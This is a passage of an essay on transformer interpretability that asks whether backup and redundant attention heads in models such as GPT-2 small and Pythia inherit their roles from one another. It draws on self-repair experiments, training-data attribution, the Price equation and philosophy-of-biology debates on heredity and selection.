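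Another possible explanation is that Head 1 and Head 3 use the same previous-token heads. When Singh and colleagues left only one head active in each layer, both Head 1 and Head 3 could work from either of two previous-token heads in layer 1. Training would improve these as Head 3 started to use them, so Head 1's input would already be in place. In a circuit with Head 3 as its only induction head, supplying a finished layer 1 from the start did shorten the sudden rise, from about 200,000 steps to about 75,000. This effect may have made Head 1 form earlier, but that is a guess. Testing it would take a run with the previous-token heads supplied and Head 3 missing.

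On this explanation Head 3 influences Head 1, but the influence is not copying. If one household digs a well, the neighbours' beans may ripen earlier too, but they aren't descended from the first household's beans. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the earlier item has to help cause the later one in a way that accounts for their likeness. Head 3 may help to explain when Head 1 became an induction head, but not why it became one, since Head 1 did so even without Head 3.

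Under the residual heads hypothesis, Head 3 would have a larger influence, because its particular mistakes would affect which labels Head 1 handles well. A different Head 3 would have produced a different Head 1. But heredity makes offspring resemble their parents, and this influence would make Head 1 good at what Head 3 is bad at. A DNA strand also serves as the template for a strand unlike itself, but a fixed rule pairs each letter with its partner, so a second round of copying restores the original sequence. Training has no comparable step that restores Head 3 from the heads that fill its gaps.

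Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the test for heredity, in which one head is altered to see whether the others acquire the alteration. They forced one head in layer 2 to attend only to the wrong label throughout training and left the rest free. If heads copied one another, attention to the wrong label should have spread. Instead the network learned the task quickly, according to them by picking up both labels and subtracting the wrong one. The other heads had adapted to the altered head without taking on its alteration. The experiment was about learning speed and did not set out to trace every head's response, but it is hard to see how copying could have produced this outcome.

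### Looking for marks of copying in the weights

Copying can also leave evidence in details that a function does not require. Recently duplicated genes share such details, and one can check whether redundant heads do too. Most of the published measurements, however, cover details that the function does require.

Gong and colleagues found two ways to identify the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small without removing any part of the model. The first compares how the size of each head's output varies across prompts with how the name movers' outputs vary. Ranking heads by this measure put a backup above another head about 93% of the time. The second looks at where each head attends from the last word of the sentence. The backups gave 19% of their attention to the right name, compared with 3% for other heads, and this ranking put a backup above another head 96% of the time. Part of this success is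 due to location, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers alone, the figures fall to 78% and 79%.

Two heads that do the same job would resemble each other in two ways even if neither was copied from the other. Each has to attend to the right name to move it, and both will be active on the same prompts.

The weights themselves are a better place to look. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure overlap by pairing up the directions in the running sum that two heads use, as closely as possible, and adding up the squared cosines of the angles between them:

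overlap = cos² *θ*₁ + cos² *θ*₂ + … + cos² *θ*₆₄

Random directions score about 5.3, and the formula from Yamagiwa and colleagues predicts a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They warn against using it as a significance test, which would put a pair of heads with an overlap of 6 six standard deviations above chance, because in trained weights even the types of pairing closest to random don't have the spread it predicts. Heads with the same function do seem to overlap in general, since the same tendency appeared in two other models of about half a billion parameters. In those models, a pair from the same class scored higher than an unrelated pair 87% and 78% of the time.

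The function mostly requires this kind of overlap, but not entirely, since a network could have put the same information in other directions. Singh and colleagues showed how arbitrary this choice is when they froze trained first layers from networks with different random starts, then trained a new second layer on top of each. All the first layers did the same job, but the second layer learned much faster when it shared a random start with the first layer. The starting weights had evidently determined which directions carried which information, so a second layer with other starting weights had to learn an unfamiliar arrangement.

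One head's arbitrary features could reach another through the matrix that turns the final running sum into scores, because training also shapes that matrix. If Head 3 happens to write its labels in certain directions, training will adapt the matrix to read those directions, and the matrix will then favour other heads that write in them too. So if Head 3 had written in different directions, Head 1 might have done so as well. Birdsong is also copied indirectly, so indirectness alone does not disqualify this as copying.

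The influence between heads runs both ways, which counts against calling this copying. Head 1 helps shape the matrix that shapes Head 3, but so do the other heads and the starting weights. Similarly, when people in a town settle on a meeting place, everyone influences everyone else and nobody is the source. No one head is responsible for the resemblance, so on Godfrey-Smith's account this is closer to mutual adjustment than to copying, though the line is not sharp.

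By contrast, this route cannot determine a head's internal coordinates, because nothing else in the network depends on them. The toy network's sign has an exact counterpart here. Multiplying a head's query and key matrices both by −1 leaves its attention unchanged, because each attention score is the product of a query and a key, and the two minus signs cancel. The flipped matrices also receive the same corrections with the signs reversed, so they remain mirror images of the unflipped ones throughout training. Random starting weights are as likely to be one version as the other.

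If neither of two heads is a copy of the other, a direct comparison of their query matrices should therefore average zero. The comparison multiplies each of the 49,152 weights in one matrix by the corresponding weight in the other, adds up the products, and scales the sum so that identical matrices score 1 and opposite ones −1. For two heads trained side by side without copying, a score of +0.3 is exactly as likely as −0.3, whatever job they share. A newly copied head would score 1, and further training would lower that score but would not tend to make it negative. The projection kernel cannot make this comparison. Neither can the older Composition Score, because it uses products of a head's matrices in which the internal coordinates cancel out.

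Nobody seems to have published this comparison for backup heads, though it needs only the weights of GPT-2 small and a few lines of code. A positive score would not always mean copying. In many recent models, which use grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of key and value matrices by design, so those weights match without having been copied. Cloned experts, which are larger components that engineers deliberately copy, would score 1 when first cloned.

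### One body of text and many heads

If redundant heads do not get their likeness from one another, they must get it from something that acts on all of them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for it in the training text. They used four models from the Pythia family, with between 14 and 160 million parameters. For each passage of text they estimated how much it contributed to making a particular head an induction head, with the formula

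influence of passage *z* on the head = −*g*(*z*) · *H*⁻¹ · *p*

Here *g*(*z*) is the slope of the loss on that passage with respect to the head's own weights, and *p* is the slope of a score for how well the head performs induction. *H* describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a given slope moves the weights. A passage has positive influence if the change in weights it causes raises the head's score.

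Chen and colleagues retrained the models to check these estimates. Leaving out the corrections from the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or held back the induction heads. Repeating those passages made the heads emerge sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random passages had no such effect.

Different induction heads depend on much of the same text, which bears on whether copying is involved. In the smallest model, the passages that most influenced one induction head overlapped substantially with those that most influenced the others, and differed from the passages that mattered to other kinds of heads. When Chen and colleagues retrained the model with an intervention on the passages chosen for one induction head, the scores of the other induction heads changed too. The influential passages tended to be very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, program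 code and strings of the same few characters. This makes sense because in such text the best guess at the next token is often whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared.

The retraining result has a possible explanation besides a common cause. Passages that speed up one head's development might speed up the others only through that head, for example if it improves the previous-token heads that they share. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the influence estimates use the slope for each head's own weights and still pick out much the same passages. Also, in the small networks of Singh and colleagues, each head learned from the same examples when none of the others was active. A common cause and some influence between heads may well both operate.

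No particular passage seems essential for induction heads to develop. Influential passages from one stage of training still worked when Chen and colleagues moved them to another, and the heads developed to some extent even when the researchers left out 95% of the training samples. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the most influential passages. Artificial text modelled on those passages also sped up the heads' development, both in the model that had supplied the patterns and in larger ones. The heads respond to the repetitiveness of text in general.

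Changing the training text changes all the induction heads at once, so the text does better than any head on the test of altering the original. But the text is a common cause of the heads rather than their parent, like the drought in the wheat field.

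## What happens when a head is removed and another compensates

Training text can shape the heads only while the weights can still change. Self-repair, the partial recovery of a network's output after an ablation, happens after training and leaves the weights unchanged. If the researcher restores the ablated head and runs the same sentence again, every other head produces the same output as it did before the ablation.

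### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in 2022 while checking that they had not missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured each head's direct effect on the scores again, several heads that had mattered little before now mattered most. Their list of eight backups is partly a matter of convenience, since it includes only heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

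Heads with other roles changed too. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", which attend to a name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer produces a very large loss. After the ablation, one of them lowered the score of "Mary" by less than before, and the other began to raise it.

With fixed weights, a head can respond to an ablation only if its input has changed, so it must be in a later layer than the ablated head. In GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, two of the name movers are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10. When a researcher ablates them, the running sum at the last word reaches the later layers without the vector that favours "Mary", and some heads there add more of "Mary" than they otherwise would.

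The same order limits which backups can respond. Two of the eight are in layer 9. All the heads in a layer read the same input, so removing the name movers cannot affect these two, and what they add to the running sum stays exactly the same. Their effect on the scores can grow only if later components or the final rescaling treat their output differently. Four more backups are in layer 10, where they can respond to the loss of the two name movers in layer 9 but not to the loss of the one in layer 10. Only the two in layer 11 can respond to all three. Wang and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from the positions they list. "Backup" therefore describes a head's importance after an ablation, and the head itself may not have changed its behaviour.

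Gong and colleagues measured head 10.6, one of the layer 10 backups, before and after an ablation. In the intact network, it already gave 29% of its attention to the correct name, "Mary", but added only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation, it added 0.21.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, in a 32-layer model. Their prompts were 1,209 factual statements with the endings removed, such as one about the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with how much that score fell after the ablation. In most layers the fall was smaller than the contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the missing output.

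In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the heads of layer 20 then contributed more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, but they concede that the name does not fit completely. The misfit matters for the question of heredity because the network, unlike the Hydra, grows no new heads.

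Attention heads accounted for only part of the compensation. The feed-forward networks in late layers often lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the layer that had favoured that answer was missing. At the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that had contributed 1.0 would have lowered the score by only about 0.3. The feed-forward networks' share of the compensation grew with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 they accounted for nearly all of it. At that layer, the size of the layer's contribution on a prompt accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the rest of the network compensated.

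### Rescaling, and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the mechanisms, this time by ablating single heads while several models read ordinary text. They define the amount of self-repair as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from one token to the next, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule could describe it.

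One mechanism involves no other head at all. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the running sum by a number *S* that is proportional to the sum's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the sum, ablating the head makes the sum shorter. The divisor falls to a smaller number *S*′, and everything that remains in the sum counts for more. For a head with nothing after it but this division, the change in the score is

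(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution

If the old score is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of the expected 0.5, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of a model with 160 million parameters, on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across models and layers, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the fraction took implausibly extreme values on individual tokens, and they had to cap it between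 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

McGrath and colleagues had seen the other mechanism in whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. A feed-forward network consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds a small vector to the running sum. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to respond to, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure", and it would count as a self-repair of 0.7, although the neuron only stopped subtracting.

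A few neurons provide much of the compensation on any one token. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from one text to another. For a head in the 160-million-parameter model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. If one of these neurons had inherited the head's function, it would probably have ranked there more often.

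Neither mechanism accounts for heads that actually start moving names. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backups in GPT-2 small also move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names too. They suggest that many heads respond to the same sign that a task remains to be done. The earliest head that can do the task does it, and its output keeps later heads from doing it again. As evidence, they cite a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution shrank when they added its own output back into its input. They call the idea speculative and list evidence against it, such as their impression that induction heads do not get repaired. If they are right, a backup does its own work in other texts, and does little in the Mary sentence because an earlier head has already acted.

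### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that does nothing until another head fails is hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues, in work published in July 2026, show why with a small formula:

score = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is 1 if the name movers are working and 0 if not, and *b* is defined the same way for the backup. While *q* is 1, the score is 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating the backup looks as harmless as ablating a head that does nothing. Once *q* is 0, the score is 1 with the backup and 0 without it. The formula also shows that a repair in a network with fixed weights changes only *q* and leaves the rule the same.

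Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates every other head twice, once in the intact network and once with the three name movers missing. It then ranks the heads by how much more they affect the output when the name movers are missing. On 96 Mary sentences, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contributions changed much more, as they report in an appendix. The table's row for everything else is what remains of the total.

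| Source of the logit difference | Intact network | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution tripled, while their output vectors grew only about 15% longer on average, so most of the increase must come from a change in what they wrote. But the other 133 heads changed as much as the backups did, by about 1.16 compared with 1.11 for the backups. The listed backups supplied a little under half of the heads' total compensation.

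To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact network. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers alone had removed 2.52 in direct contributions but lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, so the 0.57 is about a quarter of the repair, although other heads may have made up for some of the freezing. Freezing eight heads chosen at random lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. Freezing eight heads picked by an older attribution method, none of them listed backups, lowered it by 1.36, so much of the repair evidently takes place outside the list.

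The backups' response was also gradual. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' strength in steps of a quarter. The further loss from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 with the name movers at full strength to 0.104 with them off, with no abrupt switch from one head to another.

A control supports the claim that these heads are backups for the name movers in particular. Any large disturbance might make some heads look more important, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much they disturbed the network. With the real name movers ablated, the ranking put a backup above another head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941). With the matched sets ablated, it did so about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

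The other control tested the effect of rescaling by holding the network's normalisation fixed at its intact values. The figure rose from 94% to 98%, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling does not create the signal. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which measures how much of a head's lost contribution comes back, not which heads become more important.

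The evidence is thinner beyond this one circuit, because nobody has listed the backup heads in any other. Gong and colleagues tested their ranking against directly measured repair for four kinds of heads, using three forms of prompt for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but weak, averaging 0.12. For induction heads it was 0.19, which suggests that they get some repair after all.

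### Why ablation cannot reveal where a backup came from

These experiments establish that the network can compensate for a removed head, and Gong and colleagues show fairly convincingly that particular heads carry part of this capacity. The experiments cannot show how the heads acquired it. Suppose someone had made head 10.6 by copying a name mover halfway through training, and the two had then drifted apart. Ablating the name mover would reveal a backup. If the two heads had instead developed from unrelated random initializations and ended up behaving exactly like the copied pair, the ablation would give identical results.

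An ablation measures only the effects of what heads output. A trace of copying would most likely be in a head's internal coordinates, which do not affect its output. So no ablation of a finished network could detect a trace there, however many heads it removed. The reasons for saying that the backups are not copies come from the training rule and from experiments that ablate heads during training.

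The backup heads' behaviour is weak evidence against recent copying. A fresh copy would do the same as its original whenever the two received the same input, but the backups behave in several different ways. This does not count against copying long ago.

Nothing that happens during the repair amounts to copying either, because the name mover's output suppresses the backup. The backup behaves most like a name mover when the name mover is absent and so cannot be copied.

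### Like parts and unlike parts

A system can survive the loss of a part for two different reasons. It may have another part like the lost one, as when an aeroplane with two engines flies on one, or different parts may do the job, as when a town that loses its bridge gets by with a ferry and a longer road. In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally reserved the word "redundancy" for identical parts that do the same job, and used "degeneracy", with no implication of decline, for the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job. For example, antibodies with quite different structures may bind the same foreign molecule. Unlike identical parts, degenerate parts do the same thing in some circumstances and different things in others.

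In 2005, Andreas Wagner drew a related distinction between two reasons a gene may be dispensable. The genome may hold a spare copy, or many different parts may contribute to a function, so that the rest can compensate when one is lost. He called the second case distributed robustness. For instance, a cell that lacks an enzyme can sometimes send material through other reactions. Wagner argued that distributed robustness is at least as important as spare copies in protecting organisms against mutations.

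Degeneracy fits the backup heads better than redundancy does. Even the four that closely resemble name movers have different weights and contribute little to the Mary sentence in the intact network. The other four resemble name movers less. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts. They expected redundancy to appear mainly when one looks at a narrow slice of the training text, and the Mary sentences are a very narrow slice. All attention heads have the same design, but they can still differ structurally, just as Edelman and Gally would count two proteins with different sequences as structurally different even though all proteins are chains of amino acids.

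The rest of the compensation looks more like distributed robustness. Negative name movers weaken, neurons stop subtracting, and the final division uses a smaller number, but no component does the missing heads' job. The distinction between backup and distributed robustness is not sharp, because some of the 133 heads outside the list may also be backups. When Gong and colleagues identified dormant name movers by their behaviour in the intact network alone, they found five, two of which were not on the original list.

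Gene duplication produces identical parts, so redundancy in the strict sense is a reason to suspect copying. Degeneracy, where different parts do the same job, is a much weaker reason, since it can arise from duplicates that have diverged or from parts that were never alike.

### Does a function that outlasts its bearer imply inheritance?

In living things, when a function outlasts the individuals that performed it, heredity is usually the reason. Every fox alive in 1900 is dead, but foxes still hunt at night because they inherited the behavior. Someone might therefore object that inheritance must be at work whenever a function survives the thing that performed it.

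But a function can also survive because a part that already existed does more of it. When a person donates a kidney, the remaining one gradually filters more blood and makes up much of the loss. It did not inherit this ability from the donated kidney, since the two developed at the same time from the same genome and both could filter blood before the operation. An heir comes into being after the thing it inherits from and because of it, but the backup heads already existed before the ablation.

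Another problem with the objection is that if survival of the function were enough for inheritance, anything that kept the score up would be an heir, including the division by a smaller number. Even when Gong and colleagues ablated the eight backups along with the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 1.30, leaving about half of it. Some of what remains was already there before the ablation, so it would be odd to say that it became the name movers' heir when they were removed.

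Heredity also requires that a different original would have led to a different successor, and McGrath and colleagues come close to testing this within a single pass. They replaced a layer's output with its output on another prompt, so a layer that had been helping to answer a question about Honus Wagner might now carry information about somebody else. If the later layers had been getting their answer from that layer, they should have moved towards the substitute. Instead, on average, they raised the score of the original answer, which they must have computed from the rest of the network's processing of the sentence.

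## Whether persistence through training counts as heredity

An heir needs a predecessor that made it what it is. The predecessor of a backup head is the same head earlier in training, not the head it stands in for, which did not give it its abilities. If head 10.6 of GPT-2 small after 1,000 updates is the parent of head 10.6 after 2,000 updates, then every head has inherited almost all of its properties.

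Persistence through training is the best case for heredity in an ordinary network, because it passes tests that two heads side by side fail. An update adds a small correction to the old weights, so if someone altered a head at one step, the head at the next step would keep nearly all of the alteration. The internal coordinates persist too. Comparing the query matrices of one head at two neighbouring steps would give a score very close to 1, while the same comparison should average zero for two heads trained side by side. The earlier head causes the later one, resembles it, and supplies the information that makes them alike, which meets all three of Sperber's conditions for replication.

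Godfrey-Smith requires a new individual for reproduction, and persistence through training doesn't produce one. A man who has a scar at twenty and still has it at forty has kept the scar, and it would be odd to say he inherited it from his younger self.

A defender could answer that this is a matter of description, and that we may treat each training update as replacing each head with its offspring. Every head would then have exactly one parent and one offspring, and the number of heads would stay constant, at 144 in GPT-2 small. The offspring would resemble their parents almost perfectly, but no head would ever leave more offspring than another. This would give us heredity without selection, so anyone who wants selection too has to count something other than heads.

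### One change counted two ways

The obvious thing to count is strength, the amount that a head adds to the output. An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows how much depends on this choice. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's trait value, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. People usually call this first term selection. Δ*z* is the successors' trait value minus their predecessor's, and E is the average over all individuals. The second term therefore covers any change between a predecessor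 and its successors.

The equation can be checked on the earlier dish of bacteria, where each of 100 As leaves two descendants and each of 100 Bs leaves three. Let *z* be 1 for a B and 0 for an A. Then *w̄* is 2.5, the average of *w* × *z* is 1.5, and the covariance is 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.1, which is the rise in B's share from 50% to 60%. The second term is zero because every descendant has the same type as its parent.

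Suppose two heads have strengths of 0.02 and 0.01. The trait value is 1 for the stronger head, which attends to the right name, and 0 for the other, which does not. Training raises their strengths to 0.06 and 0.02 without changing their traits. We can count either the heads or units of strength of 0.01 each.

| | Counting heads | Counting units of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals at the start | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
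| Individuals at the end | 1 and 1 | 6 and 2 |
| Successors of each individual | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Average trait at the start | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Average trait at the end | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Selection term | 0 | 0.083 |
| Second term | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, *w̄* is (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.667 and the average of *w* × *z* is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. The covariance is 2 − 2.667 × 0.667 = 0.222, and dividing by 2.667 gives 0.083, which is the whole change. So whether the same two heads undergo no selection or only selection depends on how we count.

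The growth still appears when we count heads. If we take strength as the trait, the average rises from 0.015 to 0.04, and the entire rise of 0.025 is in the second term. On this count, the heads have changed, but none has reproduced more than another.

We cannot use the equation to decide which count is right, because it is an identity that holds for any assignment of successors to predecessors. Two savings accounts that grew from £2,000 and £1,000 to £6,000 and £2,000 would give the same figures, and the equation would show selection among the pounds. There is no fact about which of the six final units of strength came from which of the original two, yet counting strength assumes that each final unit descends from a particular original one. This repeats the mistake about the oak, which was to treat growth in size as the production of offspring.

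Unlike a number of individuals, strength can grow from zero and can be negative. In the toy network with two weights per part, a part's strength *ab* changes at the rate (*T* − *y*)(*a*² + *b*²). If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1, the part's strength is zero but changes at a rate of 0.01 × (*T* − *y*), whereas a population of zero has no descendants. The negative name movers have negative strength.

Counting units of strength as individuals does not always produce a selection term. The two parts of the toy network grew by the same percentage, so each unit of strength left the same number of successors. A selection term appears only when heads grow by different percentages, as in the worked example. Counting strength can still be a convenient way to record which kind of head is gaining influence, but it does not identify any parent-offspring relationships.

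### Heads that lose their roles

An attention head keeps most of its weights from one update to the next, but its function can change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuits of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. The Pythia models are unusually well suited to this because each comes with 154 saved versions from different points in training. The researchers estimated how much each connection between components mattered for a task. They then kept the smallest set of connections that gave at least 80% of the full network's performance, and scored how closely each head in that set behaved like a name mover or another known type.

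In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4, or (4,6), became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is roughly from update 1,900 to update 14,300 of 143,000. A successor head recognises an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday" or "11", and raises the score of the next one. The main successor head, (5,9), lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as (11,0) showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall. Tigges and colleagues scored only the heads that were in the circuit at each point, so some changes may look sudden because heads dropped out of the circuit, but the turnover itself seems clear.

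They then asked whether the method of solving the Mary sentences had changed along with the heads. The model used much the same three steps as GPT-2 small: detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it, and raise the other name. One difference was that its "copy suppression" heads, the counterparts of the negative name movers, helped in the last step by lowering the wrong name. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have played the same part. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads of the last step. It stayed steady after the circuit formed in all the models they tested from 160 million parameters upwards. The method therefore persisted even though some of the heads carrying it out changed.

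(11,0) could have come to fill (5,9)'s role in several ways, none of which involves copying (5,9). It may have been able to do the job all along, while (5,9)'s output suppressed it. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair, which works through weights already in place, plausibly contributes to the steady performance, but they leave the mechanism open. (11,0) may instead have learned the job as (5,9) got worse at it, because doing a job badly raises the loss, and the resulting updates strengthen any head that can help. Or (11,0) may have improved first, leaving little error to keep (5,9) in its role as training on other text changed (5,9)'s weights.

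Head (11,0) could have inherited something from (5,9) only if (5,9)'s particular way of doing the job shaped how (11,0) does it. This could have happened only through the matrix that turns the running sum into scores, which had been adapting to (5,9)'s output directions for most of training. Heads that develop together influence each other this way, but (5,9) had the role first, so the influence would run mostly from (5,9) to (11,0). A handover is therefore a better candidate for inheritance than a set of simultaneous backups. In this model, though, the influence is limited. (11,0) is in the last layer, so the many components between layers 5 and 11 that read (5,9)'s output cannot read (11,0)'s, and many other heads also shaped the final matrix.

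Ablating (5,9) in saved versions of the model from well before the handover would take little compute and would show whether (11,0) immediately begins to act as a successor head. If it does, it was already a backup. Testing whether (11,0) needed a predecessor at all would require retraining the model with (5,9) missing from the first update. If (11,0) still took up the role, (5,9) could hardly have been its parent. Singh and colleagues found that when they trained small networks without the strongest induction head, other heads took up its role.

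But only altering the predecessor would show inheritance directly. A researcher could fix (5,9)'s output matrix early in training so that it writes in chosen directions, let everything else train as usual, and compare (11,0)'s output directions with those from an ordinary run. If (11,0)'s directions had shifted towards the chosen ones, and those of heads with other jobs had not, (11,0) would have inherited one feature, the directions it writes in. Tigges and colleagues did not run such a test. Chen and colleagues have more recently studied how induction heads form in the same family of models, but not how heads lose their roles.

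### Selection among things that do not reproduce

All this assumes that natural selection needs parents and offspring, which some philosophers of biology have disputed. If they are right, the lack of parents may matter less. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat 2013) starts from an example by the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, but its quartz grains survive and end up on beaches. The average resistance of the surviving grains to weathering increases over time, although no grain reproduces.

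Suppose there are 100 grains of quartz and 100 of feldspar, and that in each century 90% of the quartz survives but only 50% of the feldspar. After one century, 90 grains of quartz and 50 of feldspar remain, and after two, 81 and 25. Quartz has risen from 50% of the grains to 64% and then 76%. If we count a surviving grain as its own single successor and a lost grain as having none, Price's selection term accounts for the whole rise. This count is well defined because grains really do disappear.

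Bourrat calls such things survivors and simulated 5,000 of them, each with a fixed chance of surviving each round, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. Selection among them is strong. After nine rounds, about 460 should remain, and their average chance of survival should be 0.90, up from 0.50 at the start. But the population soon died out. When Bourrat added one member that could reproduce but whose offspring could not, the population lasted longer but still died out after about 700 rounds. It recovered only when he replaced this member with one that could pass on the ability to reproduce, even though at most 20% of its offspring inherited it.

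In that third simulation, the offspring's chances of survival did not depend on their parents', and the share of members with the best possible chance settled at around 5%. When Bourrat gave offspring exactly the same chance of survival as their parents, members with the best chance quickly took over. In a further simulation, small random mutations could change how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce. After about 100,000 rounds, more than 99.5% of the members could reproduce. Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity result from natural selection and also aid it.

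Bourrat's account of survivors sets the loosest conditions under which a thing that merely persists can undergo selection, and heads in ordinary training do not meet them because training deletes no heads. Head (4,6) stopped working as a name mover, but it stayed in the network and may have gone on to other work. If engineers deleted a trained network's weakest heads, the remaining heads would resemble the quartz on the beach, and this would be selection in Bourrat's weak sense. It would explain which heads are left but not how any of them came to do its job.

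### Memory without parents

Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, separates reproduction into multiplication, the making of new individuals, and inheritance, and argues that only their effects on the whole population matter for Darwinian evolution. One effect, which he calls generation, is that new members replace lost ones. The other, memory, is that a change in the mix of types carries over into the next generation. He thinks a population can evolve without any individual having a parent if other processes produce these two effects.

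In his main thought experiment, a researcher synthesises bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, and makes a new batch in the same proportions. Suppose she starts with 100 resistant and 100 ordinary bacteria, of which 80 and 20 survive, respectively. The next batch of 200 has 160 resistant and 40 ordinary bacteria, of which 128 and 8 survive, so the batch after that is about 94% resistant. Nobody can say which bacterium descends from which, because the researcher used only the totals.

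Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reply that the process depends entirely on the researcher. Without her the bacteria would dwindle away, so they lack the capacity to evolve, just as someone whose every stroke is guided by underwater helpers lacks the capacity to swim. This seems too strong, since genes and viruses also depend on outside machinery to copy them. Her spreadsheet transmits the mix of types from one batch to the next, because different survivors would have led to a different batch. But she must also be able to make each type again, presumably from a stored recipe, so the case still involves a good deal of copying even though it has no parents.

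Charbonneau's natural example is closer to a network. In some fish, males and females release different steroids into the water, and the steroid level affects the sex of the next generation. Information about the population passes through the surroundings, and no single fish determines another's sex. A head might likewise change the components that read its output, and another head might later develop under those changed conditions. This would fairly describe (5,9) and (11,0) if the output directions did turn out to carry over. But Zhang and Li point out that the sex ratios of successive generations of fish are negatively correlated. A similar problem may arise for heads, because when one head does a job well, another learns it more slowly, as in the toy network. Zhang and Li add that each fish still gets its way of responding to steroids from its own parents, and heads have no counterpart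 to that.

Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, rewrites Lewontin's conditions along the same lines. In his version, minimal natural selection needs variation that affects fitness, and memory, which he defines as a correlation between the population's mix of types at successive times. Selection that can build complex adaptations also needs regeneration, the population's capacity to maintain or increase its numbers by any process that multiplies its members. Papale leaves out Charbonneau's marker between generations so that memory can also cover populations whose members merely persist. He draws here on another of Bourrat's proposals, a measure of heritability that counts the survival of a trait's bearers as well as their reproduction.

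This measure is the clearest justification in the literature for treating persistence as heredity. It is sensible for predicting a population's mix of types. If half the birds on an island next spring are this year's birds and half are their chicks, both halves help to keep the mix much as it was, so a prediction has to include both. But the measure describes what happens to the population. Applied to a network, it comes close to its maximum at every step simply because all the heads are still there and have hardly changed, as it would for a row of stones.

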